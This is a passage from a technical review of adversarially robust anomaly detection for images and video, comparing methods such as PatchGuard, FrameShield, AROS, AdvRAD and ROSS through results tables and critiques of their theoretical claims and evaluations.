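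Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) warn in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter* that cherry-picked distortions create an "illusion of success". If someone picks a distortion because it looks like the test anomalies, a high score is little evidence of how the detector will handle an unexpected fault.

COBRA's results support much of this objection. On MVTec AD, CutPaste alone gives an AUROC of 70.8% under attack, while rotation alone gives 12.9%, barely better than training without outliers. On the other three datasets, where an anomaly is a different object or garment, rotation does better than CutPaste. So how well a distortion works depends heavily on the kind of anomaly in the test, which a designer with only normal data doesn't know.

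Mixing distortions reduces the need to guess which one to use. COBRA's mixture beats both CutPaste and rotation on three of the four datasets and comes within about a point of rotation on the fourth, ImageNet. But without the filter, the mixture scores 68.2% on MVTec AD, less than CutPaste alone.

Steinwart and colleagues showed that any choice of artificial outliers contains an assumption about anomalies. A factory engineer who expects scratches and cracks has good reason to train on local damage, and the MVTec AD score then applies to faults of that kind. Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that COBRA works best on texture defects, and even within MVTec AD its AUROC under attack ranges from 99.5% for grids to 36.4% for screws.

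A stricter test would be to train COBRA on the mixture without any distortions that cut, paste or blank out a region. If the AUROC on MVTec AD fell close to the 12.9% achieved with rotation alone, most of COBRA's robustness there would come from the resemblance.

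## Placing artificial defects in part of an image or video

COBRA labels whole images, so it learns to detect whether an image contains an anomaly but not where. Someone repairing a circuit board, or looking for an accident in an hour of traffic video, also needs the location. PatchGuard and FrameShield, two detectors from 2025, train on artificial defects that cover only part of an image or video. Because the training program places each defect, it can label exactly which pixels or frames are anomalous, and adversarial training can attack each part of the input according to its label.

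PatchGuard works in the one-class setting. FrameShield does not, because its training data include real anomalous videos, labelled as such.

### How PatchGuard makes a defect

PatchGuard first locates the object in the normal image, because distorting the background beside a screw doesn't make the screw defective. It runs the image through a pretrained image classifier and applies Grad-CAM, which uses the classifier's gradients to map the regions that most influenced its output. Because a single map may highlight the wrong region, PatchGuard makes three more from versions of the image with altered colours or slight noise, and multiplies all four together. A spot with a value of 0.9 in every map ends up at 0.66, while a spot with 0.9 in one map and 0.3 in the others ends up at 0.02.

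The program picks a random point in the highlighted region and places a rectangle there, with sides between 5% and 30% of the image's width and height. It rotates the rectangle by up to 45 degrees and applies harsh distortions, such as elastic warping or heavy noise, only inside it.

The detector divides each image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A patch counts as anomalous if the distortion covers more than 5% of it, which means at least 10 of its 196 pixels. The smallest rectangles are smaller than one patch, and the largest have the area of about 23 patches.

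These labels record exactly where the program made a change, but the change may not be a defect. *PatchGuard* acknowledges that Grad-CAM may not find the object. Even when a distortion is on the object, the image can still look normal, and PatchGuard has no filter like COBRA's to reject such cases.

### Training every patch

PatchGuard's network is a vision transformer, which turns each patch of an image into a feature vector and repeatedly updates every vector with information from the others. For each patch, it computes attention weights that add up to 1 and determine how much each of the 256 patches contributes to that patch's update. A small final network gives every patch an anomaly score, and the image's score is the mean of the five highest.

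The training loss adds up the classification errors of all the patches and includes a term that spreads attention:

$$R = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j,k} A_{ijk}\,\mathbb{1}(A_{ijk} \le \delta)}$$

Here $A_{ijk}$ is the weight that patch $j$ gives to patch $k$ in attention head $i$ (a layer runs several heads in parallel), and $\delta = 1/256$ is the weight each patch would get if attention were perfectly even. The sum includes only weights at or below $\delta$. If a patch gives 90% of its attention to one patch and divides the rest evenly among the other 255, it contributes 0.1 to the sum, compared with 1 if its attention were perfectly even. A larger sum makes $R$ smaller, so training favours even attention.

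During training, a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 raises this loss. On an image with an artificial defect, the attack pushes down the scores of the distorted patches to hide the defect and pushes up the scores of the intact patches to cause false alarms. Each such image therefore trains the detector against both kinds of attack.

### Does spreading attention make a detector robust?

*PatchGuard* added the extra term partly because of a pattern in its results on brain scans. It sorted the scans into five groups by how widely the network spread its attention, and the groups with wider attention lost less localization performance under attack, both with and without adversarial training. This is only a correlation, and scans that produce wide attention may be easier for other reasons.

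They also give a theoretical argument. Let the columns of $X$ be the patches' feature vectors, and let $S$ hold the attention weights, with each column adding up to 1. An attention layer then outputs $W_v X S$, where $W_v$ is a matrix of learned weights. To change the output by a chosen amount, the attacker has to change the layer's input by some $\delta$ (a perturbation here, not the threshold above), which satisfies

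$$\|\delta\| \le \lambda_{\max}(S^+)\,\|U\|$$

$U$ combines the desired change in the output with the change in the attention weights, and $\lambda_{\max}(S^+)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the pseudo-inverse of $S$. This eigenvalue equals 1 if each patch attends only to itself and can be larger otherwise. *PatchGuard* concludes that attackers need larger changes when attention is spread out.

That doesn't follow, because the inequality gives an upper bound on how much change the attacker needs, while robustness requires a lower bound. For example, a trip that costs at most $100 is not necessarily more expensive than one that costs at most $10.

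The bound also gives no reason to prefer the even attention that the extra term encourages. If two patches each give themselves a weight of 0.75 and the other 0.25, the factor is 2. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, it is 50. But if the weights are exactly equal, one eigenvalue of $S$ is zero, the pseudo-inverse leaves it out, and the factor is 1, the same as for patches that attend only to themselves.

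Spreading attention might help because it dampens changes that point in different directions across patches, as the two-patch case shows. Suppose the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and stay fixed. If the attacker raises one patch's features by 1 and lowers the other's by 1, the averages change by only 0.5 and −0.5. If the attacker raises both by 1, both averages rise by the full 1, so a change that is the same in every patch is not dampened.

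The experiments are better evidence than the theory. Removing the extra term lowered the AUROC on MVTec AD under attack from 71.1% to 60.7%, and performance fell by 8 to 11 points on three other datasets. Giving the term five times as much weight also lowered the AUROC on MVTec AD, from 71.1% to 64.1% under attack and from 88.1% to 80.1% without one.

### Retraining older detectors

PatchGuard's advantage could come simply from adversarial training, since most industrial detectors are trained without it. *PatchGuard* tests this by adapting six of those detectors to adversarial training. The table gives detection AUROCs on MVTec AD, with attacks that use 1,000 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255.

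| Detector | Attacked, before adversarial training | No attack, after it | Attacked, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.9% | 92.3% | 14.3% |
| ReContrast | 0.0% | 93.8% | 5.1% |
| SimpleNet | 2.3% | 91.1% | 18.1% |
| GeneralAD | 13.7% | 84.6% | 24.7% |
| DRAEM | 5.1% | 83.0% | 19.2% |
| GLASS | 6.7% | 84.2% | 26.7% |
| PatchGuard | 12.9% | 88.1% | 71.1% |

PatchCore and ReContrast learn only from normal images. SimpleNet and GeneralAD also create anomalies, but by distorting features inside the network, so they have no anomalous images to train the part that turns pixels into features. DRAEM and GLASS distort images, but they remain far below 50%.

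The researchers adapted the six detectors in different ways. PatchCore has no training step to make adversarial, so they gave it only an adversarially trained feature network. Adding attacked normal images to its memory bank didn't help. For GLASS, they combined such a feature network with attacks on two parts of its loss. A specialist in one of these detectors might find a better adaptation, although the gap to PatchGuard is very large.

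GLASS's result also shows that artificial defects and adversarial training are not enough on their own. When PatchGuard trained on GLASS's defects instead of its own, it scored 62.0% under attack. So about 35 points of the 44-point gap between the two detectors come from the network and the way it is trained, and the other 9 come from the defects. The next table shows PatchGuard's results on MVTec AD when one part of it is changed.

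| Version | Detection, attacked | Localization, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Without the attention term | 60.7% | 65.3% |
| CutPaste defects | 60.3% | 60.8% |
| GLASS defects | 62.0% | 67.0% |
| NSA defects | 66.5% | 65.0% |
| ResNet-50 instead of a transformer | 27.6% | 28.3% |
| Without adversarial training | 12.9% | 12.5% |

Detection with defects from natural synthetic anomalies (NSA) comes within five points of detection with PatchGuard's defects, so PatchGuard's search for the object seems to help only moderately. Replacing the transformer with ResNet-50, an older network, hurts performance far more. The comparison is unfair, though, because ResNet-50 received each patch separately and, unlike the transformer, could not compare a patch with its surroundings. The result therefore doesn't show that attention itself makes the difference.

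PatchGuard also withstands larger budgets than COBRA on MVTec AD. At 2/255, PatchGuard scores 80.3% and COBRA 75.1%, but at 8/255 the scores are 71.1% and 34.2%. PatchGuard's designers trained a separate version for each budget.

### Finding the defect under attack

In localization, AUROC is the chance that a random defective pixel scores higher than a random intact one. The attacker tries to lower the scores of defective pixels and raise all the others. Under this attack on MVTec AD, GLASS falls from 99.3% to 8.1%, and adversarial training brings it up to only 21.2%. PatchGuard falls from 92.7% to 73.8%. It averages 81.1% under attack across eight datasets, and does best on brain scans with tumours, at 94.5%.

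A model can be good at localizing defects within an image but poor at detecting which images are defective. With screws as the normal class, PatchGuard's AUROC under attack is 86.5% for localization but 56.6% for detection, and its detection AUROC is barely different without an attack. The defective pixels in a defective image may score higher than most of the others, while a few intact patches in a normal image score just as high. Since an image's score depends on only five patches, those few can give a normal image as high a score as a defective one.

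The detection results may also overstate PatchGuard's resistance to hiding attacks. The paper's main attack formula is based on the image's score, but according to an appendix, the attacks target detection and localization together by lowering the scores of defective patches and raising those of intact ones. Raising the intact patches' scores works against an attacker who is trying to hide a defect. Suppose an attack lowers every defective patch from 0.9 to 0.4 and raises the intact patches from 0.1 to 0.5. The five highest scores are then all 0.5, so the image scores 0.5. If the attacker had left the intact patches alone, the image would have scored 0.4.

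*PatchGuard* describes an attack of this second kind and reports that the detector is robust to it, but gives no figures. An attacker could also lower every patch's score at once, a uniform change that spreading attention doesn't dampen. Five other attacks left the AUROC between 69.2% and 74.8%, but these results are little evidence of robustness, because the adapted classification attacks use the same sum over all patches and the segmentation attacks also work patch by patch.

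With capsules as the normal class, the AUROC for detection is 71.8% without an attack and 79.6% with one, which suggests that the attack is weaker than it could be. Capping each class's score under attack at its score without one would lower PatchGuard's average under attack only slightly, from 71.1% to 70.5%.

### FrameShield and labels for whole videos

Marking a surveillance video as containing a robbery is much quicker than marking every frame of the robbery. In weakly supervised video anomaly detection, each training video is therefore labelled only as normal or anomalous, and the detector has to learn to score individual frames. The ShanghaiTech training set has 175 normal videos and 63 anomalous ones in this setting, whereas a one-class detector would train only on the normal videos.

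The usual approach is to score short pieces of the video and use the highest score as the score of the whole. This makes sense for detection, since one robbery is enough to make a video anomalous. But *FrameShield* shows that it makes for weak attacks during training. If $f(x_i)$ is the score of frame $x_i$ and $j$ is the frame with the highest score, then

$$\nabla_x\, \ell\big(\max_i f(x_i),\, y\big) = \ell' \cdot \nabla_x f(x_j)$$

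where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the top score. The gradient is zero for every frame except $j$, so a PGD step changes only that frame. In a normal video, each step raises the score that is already highest, so the attack may spend all its steps on one frame. In an anomalous video, the attack lowers the top score until another frame takes its place, and then moves on to that one. Ten steps can reach at most ten frames. A real attacker can alter all of them.

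*FrameShield* compares two attacks on a detector without adversarial training, using a budget of 2/255. On the anomalous test videos of UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance footage, attacking the highest score left an AUROC of 51.2%, while attacking every frame left 0.0%. Smoother ways of combining the scores let the gradient reach more frames, but the strongest of these attacks still left 39.3%. On ShanghaiTech, when the test attack reached every frame, a detector trained against the highest-score attack had an AUROC of 37.1%, compared with 87.1% for FrameShield.

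### Guessing the missing labels

To attack every frame, the training program needs a label for each. FrameShield fills in the missing labels with estimates, called pseudo-labels, from a first detector trained on whole-video labels, without attacks. This detector uses X-CLIP, a video model related to CLIP, to turn each chunk of 16 frames into a feature vector, then scores the chunk by comparing that vector with those for the words "Normal" and "Abnormal". A chunk of an anomalous training video is labeled "anomalous" if its score exceeds 0.5. Normal videos don't need pseudo-labels, because all their frames are normal.

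The guesses contain many errors. On anomalous test videos, the first detector's AUROC is only 55.7% for TAD, a dataset of traffic accidents, and 67.1% for ShanghaiTech. It should do better on its training videos, but still make some errors.

*FrameShield* argues that adversarial training magnifies these errors, because the label determines whether the attack raises or lowers the anomaly score. Suppose the first detector labels a fight as normal. The attack then raises the chunk's anomaly score by making it look more anomalous, and training lowers the score again. The detector learns to ignore both the fight and an exaggerated version of it. If an ordinary street scene is labeled "anomalous", the attack makes it look more ordinary, and the detector learns to flag it anyway.

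Research on image classifiers gives this argument some support. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), networks that fitted wrong labels became much more vulnerable as the share of wrong labels grew, while their ordinary test error rose far more slowly. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), adversarial training on CIFAR-10 failed to converge when 80% of the labels were noisy. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that even correct labels can cause trouble, because an attacked image keeps its original label although the attack may have changed which labels fit it. The paper uses this mismatch to explain why robustness often declines late in training.

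But *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that adversarial training can suffer less from wrong labels than ordinary training does. The researchers changed 20% or 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and MNIST at random. Models trained the ordinary way eventually memorised the wrong labels and lost accuracy on test images. Adversarially trained models largely avoided this, and on MNIST they did about as well as with correct labels. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that a mislabelled image usually has many correctly labelled neighbours, and training on attacked versions of those neighbours helps keep the model from fitting the wrong label.

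FrameShield's labelling errors probably do more harm than random errors would. If the first detector doesn't recognise a certain kind of accident, it will mislabel most chunks that show one, including chunks a second apart in the same video. Smoothing then reinforces the wrong labels, because their neighbours are wrong too.

A test of the 0.5 threshold fits this explanation. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 changes which chunks count as anomalous. On ShanghaiTech's anomalous videos, this raised FrameShield's AUROC from 62.3% to 65.6% without an attack, but cut it from 61.9% to 21.7% under attack. The choice of labels can therefore affect robustness much more than ordinary detection.

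### Moving defects with exact labels

FrameShield adds artificial anomalies whose labels are certain. It picks a run of frames from a normal video and uses Grad-CAM to find an object in the first frame. It fits a rectangle around the largest highlighted region and distorts what is inside. Then it moves the distorted region along a random curved path and applies new distortions in every frame. If the path is 80 pixels long and the run has 16 frames, the region moves 5 pixels per frame.

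The next table gives the AUROC under attack for detectors trained with pseudo-labels, artificial anomalies, or both. "All" covers the whole test set, and "anomalous" covers only the test videos that contain an anomaly.

| Training | TAD, all | TAD, anomalous | UCF-Crime, all | UCF-Crime, anomalous | MSAD, all | MSAD, anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels | 73.2% | 7.1% | 71.3% | 15.4% | 64.2% | 21.7% |
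| Artificial anomalies | 70.3% | 18.7% | 68.2% | 39.4% | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| Both | 77.2% | 30.0% | 78.7% | 53.4% | 76.2% | 60.2% |

MSAD is another surveillance dataset, with anomalies such as fires and assaults. On anomalous videos, training on artificial anomalies alone works much better than training on pseudo-labels alone, even though the artificial anomalies are only distorted rectangles. Using both is best throughout. *FrameShield* calls training on pseudo-labels alone impractical, which is fair for anomalous videos but too strong for the whole test set.

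The distorted region has to move. When it stayed in one place, the AUROC for all of TAD fell from 77.2% to 53.2%, well below the 73.2% for pseudo-labels alone. So badly chosen artificial anomalies can be worse than none. Letting the region jump to random places gave 64.1%, and starting from a random region instead of an object gave 66.2%. How the object is found matters less, since object detectors did about as well as Grad-CAM.

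ShanghaiTech has true labels for every training frame, so it can be used to measure how much the imperfect labels still reduce performance. With the true labels, the AUROC under attack was 90.1% for all videos and 67.2% for anomalous ones. With pseudo-labels and artificial anomalies, it was 87.1% and 61.9%.

The FrameShield paper also tests a loss that penalises differences between predictions on the original and attacked versions of a video, like the label-free consistency losses for classifiers. The loss slightly improved detection without an attack, but on ShanghaiTech's anomalous videos it lowered the AUROC under attack from 61.9% to 32.7%.

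### Which video, or which frame?

| Dataset | All, no attack | All, attacked | Anomalous, no attack | Anomalous, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 (pedestrians) | 97.1% | 81.3% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
| ShanghaiTech | 89.5% | 87.1% | 62.3% | 61.9% |
| TAD | 85.1% | 77.2% | 50.9% | 30.0% |
| UCF-Crime | 80.2% | 78.7% | 60.1% | 53.4% |
| MSAD | 78.9% | 76.2% | 64.4% | 60.2% |

FrameShield's abstract reports an average gain of 71.0 points over earlier methods, while its introduction reports nearly 53 points overall and 68.5 on anomalous segments. The tables support the abstract. On all videos under attack, FrameShield averages an AUROC of 80.1%, 71.0 points more than the earlier detector MGFN. On anomalous videos, the average gain over MGFN is about 50 points, not 68.5. The introduction's two figures closely match the gains that *PatchGuard*'s abstract reports for images. Some of FrameShield's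 lead comes from the earlier methods' lack of adversarial training, but retraining four of them with it raised their AUROCs on all videos to only 14% to 23%.

The AUROC on all videos is much higher than on the anomalous videos alone, except on UCSD Ped2. A detector can get a high overall AUROC by recognising which videos contain an anomaly without detecting when it happens. For example, suppose 90% of the normal test frames come from normal videos and score 0.1, while every frame of an anomalous video scores 0.6. Anomalous frames then outscore 90% of the normal frames and tie with the other 10%, so the AUROC is 95%.

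Other video anomaly detectors have this problem too. *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Abdulaziz and Bondarev, 2026) examined 16 detectors on UCF-Crime. Their AUROCs ranged from 84% to 92% when frames from all videos were compared, but from 68% to 87% when frames were compared only within the same video, and the detectors' ranking changed. The detectors also gave different scores to normal footage depending on its resolution and colour encoding. The study did not test FrameShield, but FrameShield's results on TAD look similar. Even without an attack, its AUROC on the anomalous videos is 50.9%, so it barely distinguishes the accident from the traffic before it.

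FrameShield's budget is also only 0.5/255 (half a brightness level), a sixteenth of PatchGuard's. Training at larger budgets failed even with true labels for every frame. On ShanghaiTech, training with a budget of 1/255 lowered the AUROC on unattacked video from 95.4% to 68.1%. Ordinary video stores brightness in whole levels, so saving an attacked video would round each half-level change to nothing or a full level. The test therefore applies to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers into the detector. Someone who uploads an altered video file would need changes of at least a full level.

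## Defences that use no attacked outliers

Training against hiding attacks requires outliers, and the robustness depends on how well they match the real anomalies. Another approach limits how far an attack can move the score of any input, normal or anomalous. OCSDF's Lipschitz network does this, although it still trains on outliers. Other detectors rely on borrowed features, a stabilised network, a denoising model or random noise. None of them is trained on attacked outliers, and most use no outliers at all.

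### Borrowing robust features

*Killing it with Zero-Shot* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) describes ZARND (zero-shot adversarially robust novelty detection), which does no training on the normal data. It takes a network that others adversarially trained on ImageNet, removes the final classification layer, and uses the rest to turn each normal image into a feature vector. A test image's score is the sum of the distances from its vector to the $k$ nearest normal vectors.

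If an attack can move any image's features by at most $\rho$, each distance changes by at most $\rho$, so the score changes by at most $k\rho$. For example, if $k = 2$ and the nearest distances are 3 and 4, the score is 7, and an attack with $\rho = 0.5$ can only move it between 6 and 8. Adversarial training on ImageNet should make $\rho$ small, but nobody knows its value, so this bound explains ZARND's robustness but doesn't guarantee it.

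The table compares the robust network with an ordinary ImageNet network under a two-sided PGD attack. The budget is 4/255 for the first two datasets and 2/255 for the others.

| Normal data | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Robust, no attack | Robust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | 0.0% | 89.7% | 62.4% |
| MNIST | 96.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| MVTec AD | 74.8% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 30.1% |
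| Head CT scans | 90.9% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 80.1% |
| Brain MRI scans | 82.3% | 0.0% | 76.8% | 69.6% |
| Covid-19 chest images | 92.2% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 56.7% |

Robust features usually lower scores on unaltered images by a few points, but on the chest images they lower them by 20. Because ImageNet overlaps with CIFAR-10, the scans are better evidence that the features transfer. On head CT scans, ZARND scores higher under attack than RODEO (68.6%), though RODEO was tested with ten times as many attack steps.

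ZARND works poorly on MVTec AD even without an attack. The ordinary network does little better there, so the main problem is probably that one feature vector represents the whole image, and a small defect barely changes it. ZARND also works poorly when the normal data is varied and the anomalies are close to it. With all of CIFAR-10 as normal, its AUROC under attack is 95.2% when the anomalies are handwritten digits but 40.2% when they come from CIFAR-100.

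The normal data need no class labels because the method relies on ImageNet's labels instead. The attacker knows the defence and follows the gradient of the nearest-neighbour score itself. In the later COBRA tests, however, a longer attack with more starting points lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 56.0%, so the original attack was not the strongest.

### Making features return to a stable point

AROS is designed to undo an attack after it has reached the features. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) first adversarially train a classifier on labelled normal data and keep its feature layers. They then fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and sample unlikely points from it as artificial outliers. These outliers are feature vectors, not images, and the method does not attack them.

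The features then pass through a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer that treats them as the starting position of a moving point:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z), \qquad z(0) = f(x)$$

The point moves until time 5, and a final layer classifies its position as normal or outlier. An equilibrium is a place where $h(z) = 0$, so a point there stays put. The equilibrium is stable if nearby points return to it. This happens whenever each diagonal entry in the matrix of derivatives of $h$ at the equilibrium is negative and larger in absolute value than the absolute values of the other entries in its row combined. The training loss encourages this condition and keeps the training features near equilibria. One term of the loss, as printed, pushes the diagonal entries up instead of down, so the code presumably uses the opposite sign.

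For example, the equation $dz/dt = z - z^3$ has stable equilibria at 1, for normal inputs, and −1, for outliers. If an attack moves a normal input from 1 to 0.6, the input returns almost exactly to 1 by time 5. But if an attack moves an input across the boundary at 0, from 0.1 to −0.1, the equation carries it to −1, so a small change becomes a large one. Any system with two stable equilibria has such a boundary. The stability theorem guarantees that sufficiently small changes fade, but it doesn't specify how small they must be, so it doesn't guarantee robustness for any particular attack budget.

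With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, AROS scores 80.1% under a two-sided attack at 8/255, and RODEO scores 37.8%. The next table shows results with one part of AROS changed at a time.

| Version | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% |
| Random noise as artificial outliers | 85.3% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary final layer | 85.6% | 67.3% |
| Classifier without adversarial training | 90.1% | 56.7% |
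| Without the stability loss | 81.4% | 17.6% |

Most of the robustness comes from the stability loss, and the choice of outliers has little effect. SODEF, an earlier stabilised classifier that uses no outliers, already reaches 65.3% with a suitable scoring rule.

The 56.7% without any adversarial training is suspiciously high, because features from ordinary networks are easy to move. With such features, ATD fell to 2.9% at the same attack budget, and nearest-neighbour scoring fell to 0.0% at half that budget. A stabilising layer cannot detect whether an attack has already moved an anomaly's features into the normal region, but it can make the gradient tiny or inaccurate, so that PGD fails to find attacks that exist. This is gradient obfuscation, which *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) raised as a possibility for this kind of network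 years before AROS.

Mirzaei and Mathis attacked the complete detector with 1,000 PGD steps from ten starting points. AutoAttack lowered its performance to 78.9%, and a variant called Adaptive AutoAttack lowered it to 76.4%. These are general attacks on the detector's score. An attack that skipped the stabilising layer and pushed an anomaly's features directly towards those of normal images would be a more informative test.

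AROS needs class labels. With only one normal class, its initial classifier would have nothing to learn.

### Removing the attack without losing the anomaly

Purification is a popular defence for image classifiers. One version, DiffPure, adds random noise to an image to drown out the attacker's changes, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and rebuild a clean image. The rebuilt image usually shows the same object, so the classifier can still label it correctly.

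Diffusion purification may remove the detail that an anomaly detector needs. A diffusion model trained on normal images removes a scratch along with the attacker's changes and rebuilds an intact object, which the detector then accepts. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (Cao, Lin and Chen, 2024) demonstrated this problem by placing DiffPure in front of CFA, a detector that scores almost perfectly on unaltered MVTec AD images, and testing it with an attack budget of 2/255.

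| Noise steps before denoising | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.2% | 22.7% |
| 25 | 89.6% | 42.4% |
| 50 | 85.3% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 78.7% | 53.2% |
| 300 | 63.0% | 49.6% |

With little noise, the attack survives. With more, the defects disappear too, and no setting gets far above guessing under attack.

Purification can remove a defect along with the attack, so AdvRAD, Cao and colleagues' own detector, compares the purified image with the input. If the model has repaired a scratch, the difference shows where the scratch was. The detector therefore doesn't have to separate the attack from the defect.

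AdvRAD adds noise $\varepsilon$ to the input $x$ in one step and removes the model's estimate of that noise, $\hat\varepsilon$, in another:

$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \tilde x = \frac{x_k - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}}$$

The constant $\bar\alpha_k$ falls as the number of noise steps $k$ rises. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

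$$\tilde x - x = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_k}{\bar\alpha_k}}\;(\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon)$$

AdvRAD's reconstruction error is the model's error in predicting the added noise, multiplied by a constant. The model was trained only on normal images, so it predicts their noise well, but it predicts part of a defect as noise. AdvRAD uses 100 of the 1,000 possible steps. With the usual settings, this adds noise of roughly 40 brightness levels, compared with 2 for the attack. The score comes from the largest deviation in a smoothed error map, so a local defect can raise it.

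AdvRAD, which needs no class labels, scores 93.9% on unaltered MVTec AD images and 81.1% under a two-sided PGD attack at 2/255. The score under attack is about the same as PatchGuard's at this budget and above COBRA's 75.1%, although the attacks differed. It is much lower for some objects, at 38.9% for cables and 39.0% for pills. On VisA, AdvRAD scores 96.3% on unaltered images and 81.3% under attack.

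The noise also interferes with the attacker's gradient, which changes with every random draw. An attacker can counter this by averaging the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. Cao and colleagues tried it on VisA with 20 draws, and the AUROC fell from 81.3% to 73.9%, and for cashews from 72.4% to 51.2%. The main result for MVTec AD comes from ordinary PGD, so it is probably also somewhat too high.

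### Taking the median over noisy copies

Random noise can also give a guarantee for any detector. Median smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input, scores each copy and takes the median.

To see why this limits an attack, let $P$ be the chance that a noisy copy of $x$ scores at most $u$. Moving $x$ by a total length $r$ only shifts the centre of the cloud of copies. The two clouds overlap, so the chance cannot change arbitrarily. In the worst case, the copies that score at most $u$ all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight away from them. Even then, the chance at the attacked input is at least

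$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P) - r/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Now choose $u$ so that $P = \Phi(r/\sigma)$. At least half of the attacked copies then score at most $u$, so the attacked median cannot exceed $u$. The same argument in the other direction gives a lower limit. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, state the result for any percentile.

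With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.25$, for example, $\Phi(0.5)$ is 69.1%, so the attacked median must lie between the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles of the original noisy scores. This bound holds for both hiding and false-alarm attacks, whatever the attacker knows, and requires no outliers. In practice, the program estimates the percentiles from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

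More noise protects against larger attacks but can hide the anomaly. Cao and colleagues measured this by adding smoothing to AdvRAD. On bottles, noise of 0.125 gave a certified AUROC of 92.0% for changes of total length 0.1, but nothing for 0.2. Doubling the noise gave a certified AUROC of 12.4% at 0.2 and cut the AUROC without an attack from 99.9% to 66.5%. The extra noise did less harm on grids, where the certified AUROC at 0.2 was 98.2%. A total length of 0.2 is still small for a 256 by 256 pixel image, since changing every value by 2/255 has a total length of about 3.5.

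The theorem is also about the mean score, but its condition supports a claim only about the median. If 60% of noisy copies score 1.1 and 40% score 0, most exceed a threshold of 1, but the mean is only 0.66. The certified figures therefore make sense for a detector that uses the median or a majority vote.

### ROSS and attacks in both directions

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, add median smoothing to existing classifiers without retraining them. Their method, ROSS, scores 25 noisy copies and also measures how widely the scores vary. They expect anomalies to have less stable scores than normal inputs, so stability earns a bonus:

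$$S = \min(S_{95}, m) + \max(0,\, m - S_{95})\Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\Big)$$

Here high scores mean normal, $m$ is the median, and $s$ is the median distance of the scores from $m$. The threshold $S_{95}$ is a value that 95% of normal inputs exceed, and $\lambda = 0.05$. If $S_{95} = 0.6$ and $m = 0.9$, an input with $s = 0.05$ scores 1.2, while a less stable one with $s = 0.2$ scores 0.975. An input whose median is below 0.6 gets no bonus, because some anomalies have stable but low scores.

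The evidence for the stability idea is mixed. With a scoring rule called GEN, stability alone separates CIFAR-10 from anomalies with an AUROC of 70.5%. On CIFAR-100 the AUROC is 34.4%, so normal inputs there are usually less stable than anomalies. The bonus raises the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 83.7% to 84.7% and makes no real difference on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

Two earlier detectors also alter the input before scoring it, but in a chosen direction. PRO looks for a small change that lowers the score, and ODIN makes one that raises it. Stoica and colleagues argue that each resists only one kind of attack. Their results with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and a budget of 4/255 are consistent with this. MSP is the plain top-class probability, and fDBD estimates the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries.

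| Detector | False alarms only | Hiding only |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.4% | 21.8% |
| ODIN | 27.8% | 31.4% |
| fDBD | 32.9% | 30.4% |
| PRO with fDBD | 38.8% | 28.4% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 57.1% | 58.5% |

PRO improves fDBD against false alarms but makes it slightly worse against hiding, while ODIN does better than MSP against hiding but worse against false alarms. The finding is weaker on CIFAR-10, where ODIN's gain against hiding is less than a point. None of these earlier detectors resists the attacks well, since all score below 50% in the table. ROSS performs much more evenly against the two kinds of attack, but its tests attack one side at a time, so its scores would be lower under the two-sided attacks used for ZARND and AROS.

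The amount of noise determines what ROSS gains and loses. These figures are for CIFAR-10 with GEN.

| Noise ($\sigma$) | No attack | Hiding attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

Stoica and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.1 and describe the drop in performance on clean inputs as minimal, though it is more than six points relative to the lowest setting. The median smoothing guarantee does not explain the robustness at this noise level. Even a change of 2/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.43, more than four times $\sigma$, so the range the guarantee permits covers practically every percentile.

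The evidence that ROSS is robust therefore comes from attack tests, and the main ones target the original score instead of the smoothed one. An additional test attacked ROSS itself by averaging gradients over five noisy copies, with a budget of 4/255. This attack was weaker than the one that ignored the defence, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. That is limited reassurance, because the same technique clearly strengthened the attack on AdvRAD. ROSS also needs a classifier trained on labelled normal classes, but it is fast, taking 11.4 milliseconds to score an image on a graphics card, compared with 9.6 for MSP alone.

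### A certificate for stretched and shifted signals

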